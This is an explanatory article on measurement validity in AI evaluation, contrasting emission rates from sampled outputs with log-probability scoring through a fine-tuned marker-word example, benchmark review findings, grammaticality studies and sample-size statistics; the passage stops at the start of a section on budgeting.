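# Measuring what you mean in AI evaluation: direct measures, proxies, and the case of emission rate versus log-probability

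## What an evaluation measures, and two ways to read a language model

In an AI evaluation, a researcher gives a model a set of prompts or tasks, records something about how it responds, usually as a number, and uses that record to support a claim about the model. The claim usually goes beyond what was recorded. For example, the researcher may claim that the model reasons well, or that training has left it with some habit. Whether the number supports the claim is a question about measurement, which psychologists worked on for decades before large language models existed.

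Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish measurement, evaluation and claim in *Measurement to Meaning*, using an example from competition mathematics. A system answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad correctly. The 75% accuracy is the measurement. Interpreting it as proficiency in competition-level algebra is an evaluation, and saying that the system has human-level mathematical reasoning is a claim, though both rest on the same 15 answers. Keller, Steed and Bergman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many AI evaluations do not specify precisely what was measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid.

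### Constructs, measures and proxies

A study's *construct* is the property it makes a claim about. The *dependent variable* is the quantity the researcher records to see whether the construct has changed.

Suppose a doctor suspects that a patient has an infection and takes the patient's temperature. The infection is the construct, and the thermometer reading is the dependent variable. The reading is also a *proxy*, a measure of something else that the doctor uses because she expects it to change with the infection. A *direct measure* observes instances of the construct itself, as the claim defines it. Growing bacteria from the patient's blood comes much closer to that. Whether a measure is direct depends on the claim. If the doctor says only that the patient has a fever, the thermometer reading is a direct measure.

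Temperature is quick and easy to measure, and it works well for many purposes. But some infections cause no fever, and heatstroke raises the temperature without any infection. A less obvious problem arises when temperature is used to judge treatments. Paracetamol lowers a fever without killing the bacteria, so a doctor who looked only at temperature would count it as a cure. A proxy can track its construct well among untreated patients and stop tracking it once somebody intervenes. This matters for AI because researchers often measure a model before and after an intervention, such as a round of training.

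Salaudeen and colleagues use "construct" only for abstract concepts that nobody can measure directly, such as trustworthiness, and call a directly observable property a "criterion". Other authors use "construct" more broadly, for whatever property a claim is about, including one that a researcher can count. The broader sense suits claims about behaviour.

Proxies are common in AI research. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give the example of validation loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text held back from its training, which researchers record in place of performance on a task. They argue that when the researcher tests the right model and only the outcome is a stand-in, the main risk is that the study measures the wrong phenomenon, rather than that its finding fails to generalise. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language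 Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automated grading favours whatever a machine can score readily, and so can favour proxies over the construct of interest.

### Validity and reliability

A measure has *validity* to the extent that it measures the construct it is supposed to measure, and *reliability* to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated. For example, if a bathroom scale always reads three kilograms too high, a person who steps on it ten times gets ten matching readings, all of them wrong. Repeated weighing won't reveal the error, but checking the scale against a known weight or a second scale will.

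The same scale works well for measuring how much weight the person lost over a month, because the error cancels when she subtracts one reading from the other. Whether a measure is valid therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. Salaudeen and colleagues also take this view, and add that a claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that reliability is easy to check for a language model because a researcher can sample it repeatedly, although the researcher must also check stability from one model version to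 the next. A narrow error bar from thousands of reruns is evidence only that the measurement is reliable.

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which tried between 1950 and 1954 to specify what psychologists should investigate about a test before publishing it. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, illustrated the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) with an invented test, X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he is told he has failed an exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, he needs only that coefficient and a description of the conditions. If he says that X measures proneness to anxiety, he is interpreting the scores, and someone else could argue that X measures academic ambition and that ambitious students sweat when they fail.

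Cronbach and Meehl settle the matter by adding further imaginary results. X correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the student's fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has next to no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Three kinds of evidence appear in the example, and each has a name:

- *Predictive validity* is a measure's success in forecasting the outcome that people use it to forecast.
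- *Convergent validity* is a measure's agreement with other measures of the same construct.
- *Discriminant validity* is a measure's failure to respond to things that are not the construct.

Campbell and Fiske presented convergent and discriminant validity as a pair, and showed how badly a measure can do without discriminant validity. They used data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934 on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, each assessed by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of *different* traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two methods' measurements of the *same* trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Most of what the ratings recorded came from the rating method, and very little from courtesy or honesty in particular. Someone who saw only the ratings would have found strong, orderly correlations and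 might well have trusted them.

A proxy can become a better measure than the standard it was first checked against. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first had reason to trust a column of mercury because it rose when things felt hotter to the touch. Then observers found that they agreed with each other about the readings and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually a physical theory explained the expansion. With all this evidence, the thermometer was a better measure than touch, the original standard. Writers on AI evaluation have adopted the psychologists' vocabulary mostly unchanged. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), for instance, the predictive question is whether an evaluation score predicts performance in real-world deployment.

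### A model with a marker word

A researcher fine-tunes a trained language model, which means she trains it further on a small set of examples. In every example, the reply opens with the same marker word, which almost never begins a reply otherwise. The model learns this behavior, and she wants to know how far it has spread to ordinary prompts, meaning prompts unlike those in the training examples.

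The construct is the model's tendency to open its replies to ordinary prompts with the marker word. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would class the study as a propensity evaluation, which measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, rather than a capability evaluation, which measures how well it can perform a task. The behaviour is trivial, which is an advantage because anyone can check whether a reply opens with the word. If two measures of the habit disagree, a vague definition can't be the reason.

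The researcher has two dependent variables to choose from, and both come out of the way a language model produces text.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A program then selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the model on the longer text. This repeats until the program selects a special stop token or the text reaches a maximum length (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026).

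The model supplies probabilities, and the *decoding settings* determine how a token is chosen from them. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling instead picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about 30% of the time. Samplers usually have a temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. As *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains, a temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, higher values flatten it, and values approaching 0 bring sampling closer to greedy decoding.

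Temperature alone never rules a token out. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that every token keeps some positive probability. Top-k sampling removes all but the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

The differences are easy to see with invented numbers. Say that after some ordinary prompt the fine-tuned model gives only three tokens any real chance of opening the reply: "The" at 0.60, "Sure" at 0.30 and the marker word at 0.10. (Unusual words often take up several tokens; here the marker is one.)

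| Decoding setting | "The" | "Sure" | Marker word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5, no cut-off | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same model and prompt can thus produce the marker word in 10% of replies, about 2%, or none, depending on the decoding settings. A statement about how often a model does something is incomplete unless it includes those settings.

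### Generating replies and scoring texts

Language models assign probabilities to sequences of words, and they generate text by sampling possible next words (lecture slides, *Large Language Models*, Vassar College, 2025). Each of these gives researchers a way to read the model.

She can give the model ordinary prompts, generate replies and count those that open with the marker word. To do this she needs a *detector*, which is the rule, classifier, model or person that decides whether a reply shows the behaviour. Here a one-line program that checks the first word is enough. The *emission probability* is the chance that one sampled reply to a given prompt shows the behaviour. The *emission rate* is the share of generated replies that show it, over a stated set of prompts and settings, and it estimates the average of the emission probabilities. If four prompts have emission probabilities of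 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, and with enough replies to each prompt the emission rate will settle near 30%.

Or she can write the text herself and ask how probable the model finds it. She picks a reply, perhaps one that opens with the marker word, and looks up the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. The probability of the whole reply is the product of these, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Products of this kind shrink fast. A reply of 200 tokens at 0.5 each has a probability of about 6 in 10⁶¹. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

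log P(reply | prompt) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

The logarithm of a number is the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. The natural logarithm uses the base e, about 2.718, and its unit is the *nat*. The *log-probability* of a text is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it in a given context. It is zero if the text is certain and negative otherwise. The 200-token reply has a log-probability of about −139 nats, and a text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has one of about −4.6. Halving a probability lowers its logarithm by 0.69 nats, and dividing it by ten lowers it by 2.3.

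To score the second and later tokens of a chosen text, the researcher has to decide which earlier tokens to give the model. In *teacher forcing*, she gives it the tokens of the chosen text, regardless of what the model would have written. If her text opens with the marker word and the model would almost certainly have opened with "The", she still puts the marker word in place and reads off the probability of the next token given that opening. The method comes from training. The formula in the University of Washington's *Natural Language Generation* slides uses the probability of each correct token given the correct tokens before it. Validation loss, the proxy that König and colleagues mention, is normally the negative log-probability computed this way, averaged over the tokens of a held-out text.

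"Log-probability" is a standard term, but "emission rate" is a descriptive label for something that papers call by other names. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the "elicitation probability" of a query as the probability that a sampled output has a specific behaviour, which is the emission probability of a single prompt. Its "behavior frequency" is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, which is different from an emission rate. For the four prompts above and a threshold of 0.5, the behavior frequency would be 25%, while the average emission probability is 30%. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) refers to the "probability" of a "target behavior" over a whole distribution of inputs, which is what an emission rate under greedy decoding estimates.

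The two readings are mathematically related because both draw on the same next-token probabilities, but they require very different amounts of computation. When Jones and colleagues studied how likely models were to give out instructions for making dangerous chemicals, they could score one fixed sentence of instructions in a single run of the model, whereas repeated sampling took many runs. They used log-probabilities for most of their experiments, but wrote that the probability of one specific output may not reflect how likely the model is to produce useful instructions, and that repeated sampling comes closer to what they wanted to measure.

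## Stating the construct and judging how direct a measure is

Jones and colleagues could judge between the two readings because they had already decided what they wanted to measure. A researcher who picks the number first has nothing to compare it with. The first step is therefore to write down the claim in enough detail that someone else could judge whether a given number supports it.

### A template for the claim

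*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for stating what an evaluation measures, which is the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. Its example is ChatSearch, an imaginary search engine that answers in conversation. Testers who deliberately provoked ChatSearch found that it can produce stereotypes, and the product team wants to know how big the problem is. Here the amount is the prevalence, the concept is stereotyping, the instances are ChatSearch's responses, and the population is typical user interactions.

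Each part can go wrong separately. If the team reuses the testers' provocative prompts, it will vastly overestimate how often ordinary users meet stereotypes, because those prompts come from a different population. The choice of instance also matters, because an annotator who sees only the response may label it differently from one who also sees the query.

For the marker-word study, the researcher might fill in the template like this:

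| Part of the claim | What the researcher writes down |
|---|---|
| Amount | The average, over prompts, of the chance that a reply shows the behaviour |
| Concept | The first word of the reply is the marker word, in upper or lower case, ignoring any spaces before it |
| Instances | Single replies from the fine-tuned model, sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off and no standing instructions before the user's message |
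| Population | Requests that people send to a general-purpose chat assistant, except those in the format of the training examples |

This settles several questions that the phrase "the model's tendency to open its replies to ordinary prompts with the marker word" left open. A reply that begins with "Sure!" before the marker word doesn't count. The claim includes the decoding settings because they can change the answer from 10% to zero, as in the earlier example.

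The population of prompts can matter just as much. Suppose the model opens 5% of its replies to factual questions with the marker word, and 60% of its replies to coding requests. If four-fifths of the prompts are factual questions and the rest coding requests, the emission rate is 16%. If the two are equally common, it is 32.5%. Both figures are correct, but they describe different populations.

Chouldechova and colleagues also separate the quantity a researcher wants to know (here, the average emission probability) from the formula she uses to estimate it (the emission rate). She can then use ordinary statistics to put error bars on the estimate, or to correct it if her sample has too many coding requests. She can't use the template to decide which claim is worth making, which Chouldechova and colleagues list as a major limitation.

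### From a loose concept to a precise one

The marker word is an easy case because everyone recognises it. Evaluators more often want to measure something like fairness or reasoning, which people understand in different ways. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how to get from such a concept to a number, using a framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

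- The *background concept* is the whole range of things that people mean by a term.
- The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, which connects the term to things that somebody can observe.
- The *measurement instruments* are the tools that produce the numbers, such as classifiers, scoring rules and guidelines for annotators.
- The *measurements* are the numbers themselves.

Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instruments without writing an explicit definition. This makes it hard to know what they have measured.

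Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. She then picks a general definition, such as text that has dehumanising associations or threatens people's sense of dignity. This definition is too loose for counting, so she looks in the research literature for linguistic patterns that make text demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern's count in a reply is a variable, and the sum of these variables is the amount of demeaning text. She decides who or what will do the counting only after these steps.

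The explicit definition lets people who know nothing about machine learning help decide what should be measured. Someone with a disability might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". This is a fault in the definition, and more careful annotators won't fix it. A bug that drops one of the patterns from the sum is a fault in the instrument, and it can be fixed without changing the definition.

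Wallach and colleagues find that the definition is missing from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test items) for stereotyping. Both give a general account of what a stereotype is and leave crowdworkers to fill in the rest from their own understanding. One worker may count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype while another does not. Even a concept that sounds precise can require such choices. To measure how often a model repeats its training data word for word, somebody has to decide whether 30 repeated tokens are enough or 50 are needed, and the answer can matter in a copyright dispute.

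Wallach and colleagues have met the objection that current evaluations more or less work and everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer good enough now that people use these systems in so many real settings, but they concede that changing the practice will take a lot of work. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) tests whether AI can help with some of that work, specifically turning a broad concept into a written specification. Two case studies found that AI assistance made the task more feasible, though they also revealed limitations.

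### What 445 benchmarks did

Wallach and colleagues argue from examples, which can't show how common the problem is. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) provide counts in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used and how it scored them.

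| What the benchmark's authors did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Took at least some tasks from whatever data was readily available | at least 27.0% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Where authors did give a definition, the reviewers judged that 47.8% of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical case.

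These percentages are imprecise. Two reviewers independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and whether a definition is "contested" is a matter of judgement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The review is still good evidence that many benchmark authors skip the steps Wallach and colleagues describe, even if the true percentages differ by several points.

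The reviewers also recorded whether the authors' claims fitted the scope of their own definition, answering yes 435 times and no 18 times. So authors rarely claim more than their definitions allow. The problem seems to be more with the definitions, and with whether the tasks match them.

Three of the eight recommendations from Bean and colleagues bear on the choice of what to record:

- *Justify the metric.* The authors of a benchmark should explain how both the tasks and the scoring follow from the definition.
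- *Measure only the phenomenon.* About a fifth of the benchmarks demand a structured format such as JSON, and a model may fail because of the format when it knows the answer. Researchers should test that skill separately, and check any program that extracts answers from replies.
- *Analyse the errors.* If failures come from something other than the phenomenon, the measure needs to change.

On error analysis, Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation of dangerous capabilities by Phuong and colleagues, who ran the same tasks repeatedly. The highest scores came from replies that the models were unlikely to generate, so the models could do the tasks but would usually fail. In the template, the amount would therefore have been the best score for the claim "the model can do this" and the average score for "the model usually does this."

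Most of these benchmarks score what a model writes. The reviewers recorded 422 cases in which the metric needed only the model's outputs and 32 in which it needed access to the model, for instance to its token scores. But a measure based on outputs can still be indirect. A multiple-choice answer is an output, yet as Bean and colleagues point out, multiple-choice questions rarely resemble the way people use these models.

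### The gap between measurement and claim

Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, and conclude that the benchmark is generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They are more cautious about using the same scores to support a claim about logical reasoning, which goes much further beyond the scores.

Salaudeen and colleagues build their framework around this gap. They first ask whether the claim is about a directly measurable criterion or about a construct in their narrower sense. Accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. The marker-word habit, as the researcher defined it above, is also a criterion.

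Next they ask whether the claim is about the property the researcher measured or a different one. Suppose a system solves olympiad problems accurately. Someone might conclude that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The textbook claim is a fairly small step, because olympiad problems often call for similar techniques. The claim about expert reasoning needs much stronger evidence, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and olympiad scores provide little evidence of these.

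They also ask whether the argument relies on a construct as an intermediate step. For example, someone could infer mathematical reasoning ability from olympiad scores, then infer performance on textbook questions from that ability. Either step could fail, even though olympiad scores and performance on textbook questions are both measurable.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue against discarding a measurement just because it can't support the most ambitious claim. Accuracy on Olympiad problems may be poor evidence of general reasoning but good evidence of something narrower. A researcher whose measure doesn't fit her claim can therefore look for a better measure or narrow the claim, and narrowing the claim is often easier.

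Whether a measure is direct depends on the claim, as it did with the thermometer. The table below compares the emission rate with the log-probability of one researcher-written reply that begins with the marker word.

| Claim | Emission rate | Log-probability of the chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model opens a certain share of its replies to ordinary prompts with the marker word | Direct | Proxy |
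| Fine-tuning made this particular reply more probable | Proxy | Direct |
| Fine-tuning gave the model a disposition to use the marker word | Proxy | Proxy |

Counting is an impractical way to test the claim about one particular reply. If the reply is 200 tokens long, the model might never produce it exactly, however many samples the researcher draws, but she can compute its probability in a single run. For the claim about the share of replies, the log-probability of one text leaves out all the other replies that could open with the marker word. Researchers have found models on which the two measures disagree, so the choice of measure affects a study's conclusions.

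A direct measure can still be inaccurate. An emission rate estimated from twenty replies is direct but very rough, and a good proxy might well be more accurate.

### How often, and how disposed

In the last row of the table, the emission rate is only a proxy because a disposition is more than a frequency. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wine glass, which is fragile even if it never breaks, because it *would* break if someone hit it hard enough. The paper argues that the capabilities and propensities of AI systems are also dispositions. A capability shows in how behaviour changes as a task gets harder, and a propensity in how it changes with incentives.

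They write the thing to measure as a conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour, π is the features of the situation that affect it, and θ is the properties of the system. To measure the disposition, a researcher keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability of v changes. For arithmetic, she might vary the number of steps, digits and carries, and plot the chance of a correct answer against each. The result is a curve or a surface, and averaging would reduce it to one number.

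Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the problem with the average by imagining people who want to know how hot a cup of tea is but have no theory of heat. They dip in several tubes of unknown liquid, each with one mark on it, a piece of chocolate and their own hands. They note whether each liquid passes its mark, whether the chocolate melts and whether anyone flinches. Five of the eight tests come out positive, so they announce that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to produce a higher figure, but the figure also depends on which objects they happened to have. Voudouris and colleagues think a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same defect. At best, it estimates the share of correct answers on similar collections of problems.

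For some claims, that share is what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose two fine-tuned models have an emission rate of 20% on the same prompts. Model A opens with the marker word 20% of the time whatever the prompt. Model B opens with it only when the prompt asks for a list, and does so every time, but just one prompt in five asks for one. A company that wants to know how many of its customers will see the marker word next week can treat the two models alike, as long as customers keep asking for the same things. If the share of prompts asking for lists doubles, Model B's rate will double while Model A's stays at 20%.

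To get closer to the disposition, the researcher could suppose that the habit depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training examples, score each prompt for resemblance, and then measure the emission rate at each level. Voudouris and colleagues insist on scoring the situations before running the model, since otherwise "resemblance" could come to mean whatever sets off the marker word. This method still relies on counting emissions, but the researcher chooses the prompts to test an explanation.

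She would also have to say which system has the disposition. A company might add a filter that deletes the marker word from the start of every reply. Customers would never see the word there, but the model would be as disposed to write it as before, just as a fragile glass stays fragile inside a protective box.

The main difficulty is knowing what to vary. Voudouris and colleagues admit that there is no mature theory of which features of a situation matter for AI systems, and they offer only toy illustrations, with no experiments. Their two main categories don't fit the marker word very well, because resemblance to the training examples is neither a difficulty nor an incentive, though they allow that there may be other kinds of disposition. A researcher who can't yet say what drives a behaviour can still report how often it occurs in a stated population, as long as she doesn't present the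 rate as a measure of the disposition.

### When probability is closer to the construct

For the marker word, the obvious measure is a count of what the model writes. When the claim is about what a model knows, log-probability can be the more direct measure. Suppose a linguist wants to know whether a model has learned English grammar. She could show it sentences, ask "Is this sentence grammatical?" and count the right answers. Or she could take a *minimal pair*, two sentences that differ only in one grammatical error, such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge", and check which one the model assigns the higher probability.

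In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the models assigned to text. The answers were generally a worse guide to what the models knew, and they agreed less with the probabilities as the questions moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong answers are not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

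Hu, Wilcox and colleagues argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2026) that to say whether a sentence is grammatical, a model has to know what "grammatical" means and be able to answer questions truthfully, as well as know the grammar. A model that had never seen the word "grammatical" in training could have learned the structure of English well and still fail. In Bean and colleagues' terms, asking the model doesn't measure only the phenomenon, which here is knowledge of grammar.

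Kauf (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found similar evidence about meaning by testing whether models can tell plausible sentences from implausible ones, both in minimal pairs and in short scenarios. Log-probabilities were a more reliable measure than asking the model, which gave inconsistent and often poor results. This held for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and for models trained further to follow instructions, although the further training sometimes made log-probabilities less sensitive to plausibility. Models have changed a lot since these studies, and newer ones may answer such questions much better. A wrong answer would still leave open whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed at some other part of the task.

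One objection is that probability and grammaticality are different things. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which was extremely improbable when he wrote it but is grammatical. Leivada and colleagues also argue that if a language model's probabilities reveal grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. People can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so a model that needs the comparison differs from them.

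Hu and colleagues accept that the two things are different. They treat the probability of a sentence as the result of two factors, the message m that it conveys and whether the writer expressed that message grammatically (g = 1) or made an error (g = 0):

P(sentence) = Σ P(sentence | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all messages m and both values of g

If errors are rare, the log-probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly the log-probability of its message. An ungrammatical partner with one error has roughly the same log-probability, minus a penalty for the error. When the linguist subtracts one from the other, the message's log-probability cancels out, much as the bathroom scale's constant error does when someone measures a change in weight.

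Suppose a common message has a log-probability of −20 nats, a rare one has −35, and a grammatical error lowers either by 5. The grammatical sentences then score −20 and −35, and their ungrammatical partners score −25 and −40. The grammatical sentence scores higher in both pairs, but no single threshold separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, because the grammatical sentence with the rare message (−35) scores below the ungrammatical one with the common message (−25). Hu and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2, an early language model. It gave "The moons emerge", which is grammatical but describes something people seldom write about, a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

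They tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the theory predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and less strongly when the sentences differed more in meaning. The difference in log-probability within a pair also correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found the two sentences. The theory predicts that this second correlation should also weaken as the meanings diverge. It did in English, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese.

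The models preferred the grammatical sentence in about 80% of English pairs. But when Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences instead of comparing them in pairs, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after they corrected for sentence length and word frequency. Guessing would give 50%.

This answers the argument about thresholds fairly well, because the theory predicts poor separation even for a model that knows the grammar. String probability is still a proxy for grammatical knowledge, though. The method depends on pairs that match closely in meaning, and when a model gives the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability, the linguist has to work out whether the model lacks the knowledge or the pair is poorly matched. Log-probability is nevertheless a closer proxy than the model's answer to a question about grammar.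 If the claim were that the model gives people correct advice about grammar, its answers would be the direct measure.

The result also does not carry over to claims about what a model writes. Hu and colleagues remark that language models almost always produce grammatical sentences under standard sampling, even though the probabilities they assign to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap substantially. Using that overlap to estimate how often a model makes grammatical errors would give far too high a rate. Measuring the rate requires generating text and counting the errors.

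## Measuring an emission rate by counting outputs

Counting a behaviour in generated text takes several decisions, and most of them can change the answer. The researcher should make them before she sees any results, so that she can't pick the options that give the rate she expected. In order, she should:

1. Choose prompts that represent the population in the claim.
2. Fix the decoding settings to match the use that the claim describes.
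3. Decide how many prompts to use and how many replies to generate for each.
4. Write the detector and check it against human labels.
5. Decide how refusals, empty replies and cut-off replies will enter the count.
6. Generate the replies and count.
7. Report the rate with an interval.

### Prompts and decoding settings

The best prompts are a random sample of the requests the claim is about. If the researcher can only get a public collection of conversations, her result applies to requests like those, and she should say so.

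The decoding settings, any standing instructions and the maximum reply length should also match the claim. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make replies vary less, unless the lower temperature is the one under study. In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions at temperature 1, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions, so its average score is 2/3. At temperature 0 it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets every question right on which its chance was above 1/2, and its average score rises to 3/4. The scores also differ more from question to question, which can make the average less precise.

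### How many replies

Suppose for now that each reply answers a different prompt, so that the replies are independent of one another.

The researcher generates 300 replies and finds no marker words. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The 95% upper limit, meaning the highest rate that would produce no marker words at least 5% of the time, is therefore just under 1%. When no marker words appear, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of replies, so it would be about 0.1% for 3,000 replies and would never reach zero.

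She needs more replies to compare two rates, such as the rates before and after fine-tuning. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of replies per condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the study 80% *power*, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 replies per condition. Telling 5% from 6% would take about 8,200 per condition.

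She can lower these numbers by giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference on each prompt, as Miller recommends. This removes some of the variation that comes from the prompts. If the two models' results on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, she would need about 310 prompts instead of 430.

### Repeated replies to the same prompt

Researchers often generate many replies to each of a few prompts. If they generate 20 replies to each of 50 prompts, the resulting 1,000 replies are not 1,000 independent observations.

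The two models from earlier both have an emission rate of 20%. Model A has the same chance of using the marker word on every prompt, so all 1,000 of its replies are independent. With Model B, the prompt determines whether the word appears, so a second reply to the same prompt adds no information, and its 1,000 replies tell us only as much about the rate as 50 independent ones would.

Most models fall between Model A and Model B, and the *within-prompt correlation*, ρ, measures where. It is the variance of the emission probabilities across prompts, divided by r(1 − r), where r is their average. ρ is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B. For the four prompts with emission probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.12 and r(1 − r) is 0.21, so ρ is 0.57.

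With m replies per prompt, the *design effect* is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the number of independent replies that would be equally informative. With 20 replies per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 replies are as informative as about 150 independent ones. If the emission rate is 10%, the margin of error is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if all 1,000 replies were treated as independent. Generating more replies to the same prompts hardly helps, because 50 prompts with this correlation can never give more information than 50/0.3, or about 167, independent replies.

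The same problem affects a count of zero. If the researcher finds no marker words in 1,000 replies to 50 prompts, the shortcut above gives an upper limit of 0.3%. But if the model behaves like Model B, her effective sample size is 50, and the limit is about 6%.

Correlations on real tasks can be much higher than 0.3. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median correlation of 0.74. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. An interval that treated all the runs as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and the correlation may well be lower at higher temperatures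 or for habits like the marker word. A researcher can estimate the correlation for her own task from a pilot with two or three replies to each prompt.

Prompts can also resemble one another. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly scored a small model on sets of 100 problems from a mathematics benchmark that makes many versions of each question from a template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. A researcher who writes ten requests and has a program turn them into a hundred by changing the names has something much closer to ten prompts than to a hundred.

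As a remedy, Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and the clustered version allows replies to the same prompt to be correlated. The researcher scores each reply 1 or 0, subtracts the overall rate, and adds up the results within each prompt. She then squares these totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the total number of replies. If every prompt has the same number of replies, she can get nearly the same answer by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' emission rates by the square root of the number of prompts.

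Miller applied the clustered calculation to benchmarks with several questions about one passage or one question translated into several languages. Of two reading tests, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP but only 1.10 times on RACE-H.

All this assumes the claim is about a wider population of prompts. If it is only about these 50 prompts, the differences between them are not sampling error, and the margin in the example shrinks from 4.8 points to about 1.6. The researcher has to say which claim she is making.

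### Dividing the budget

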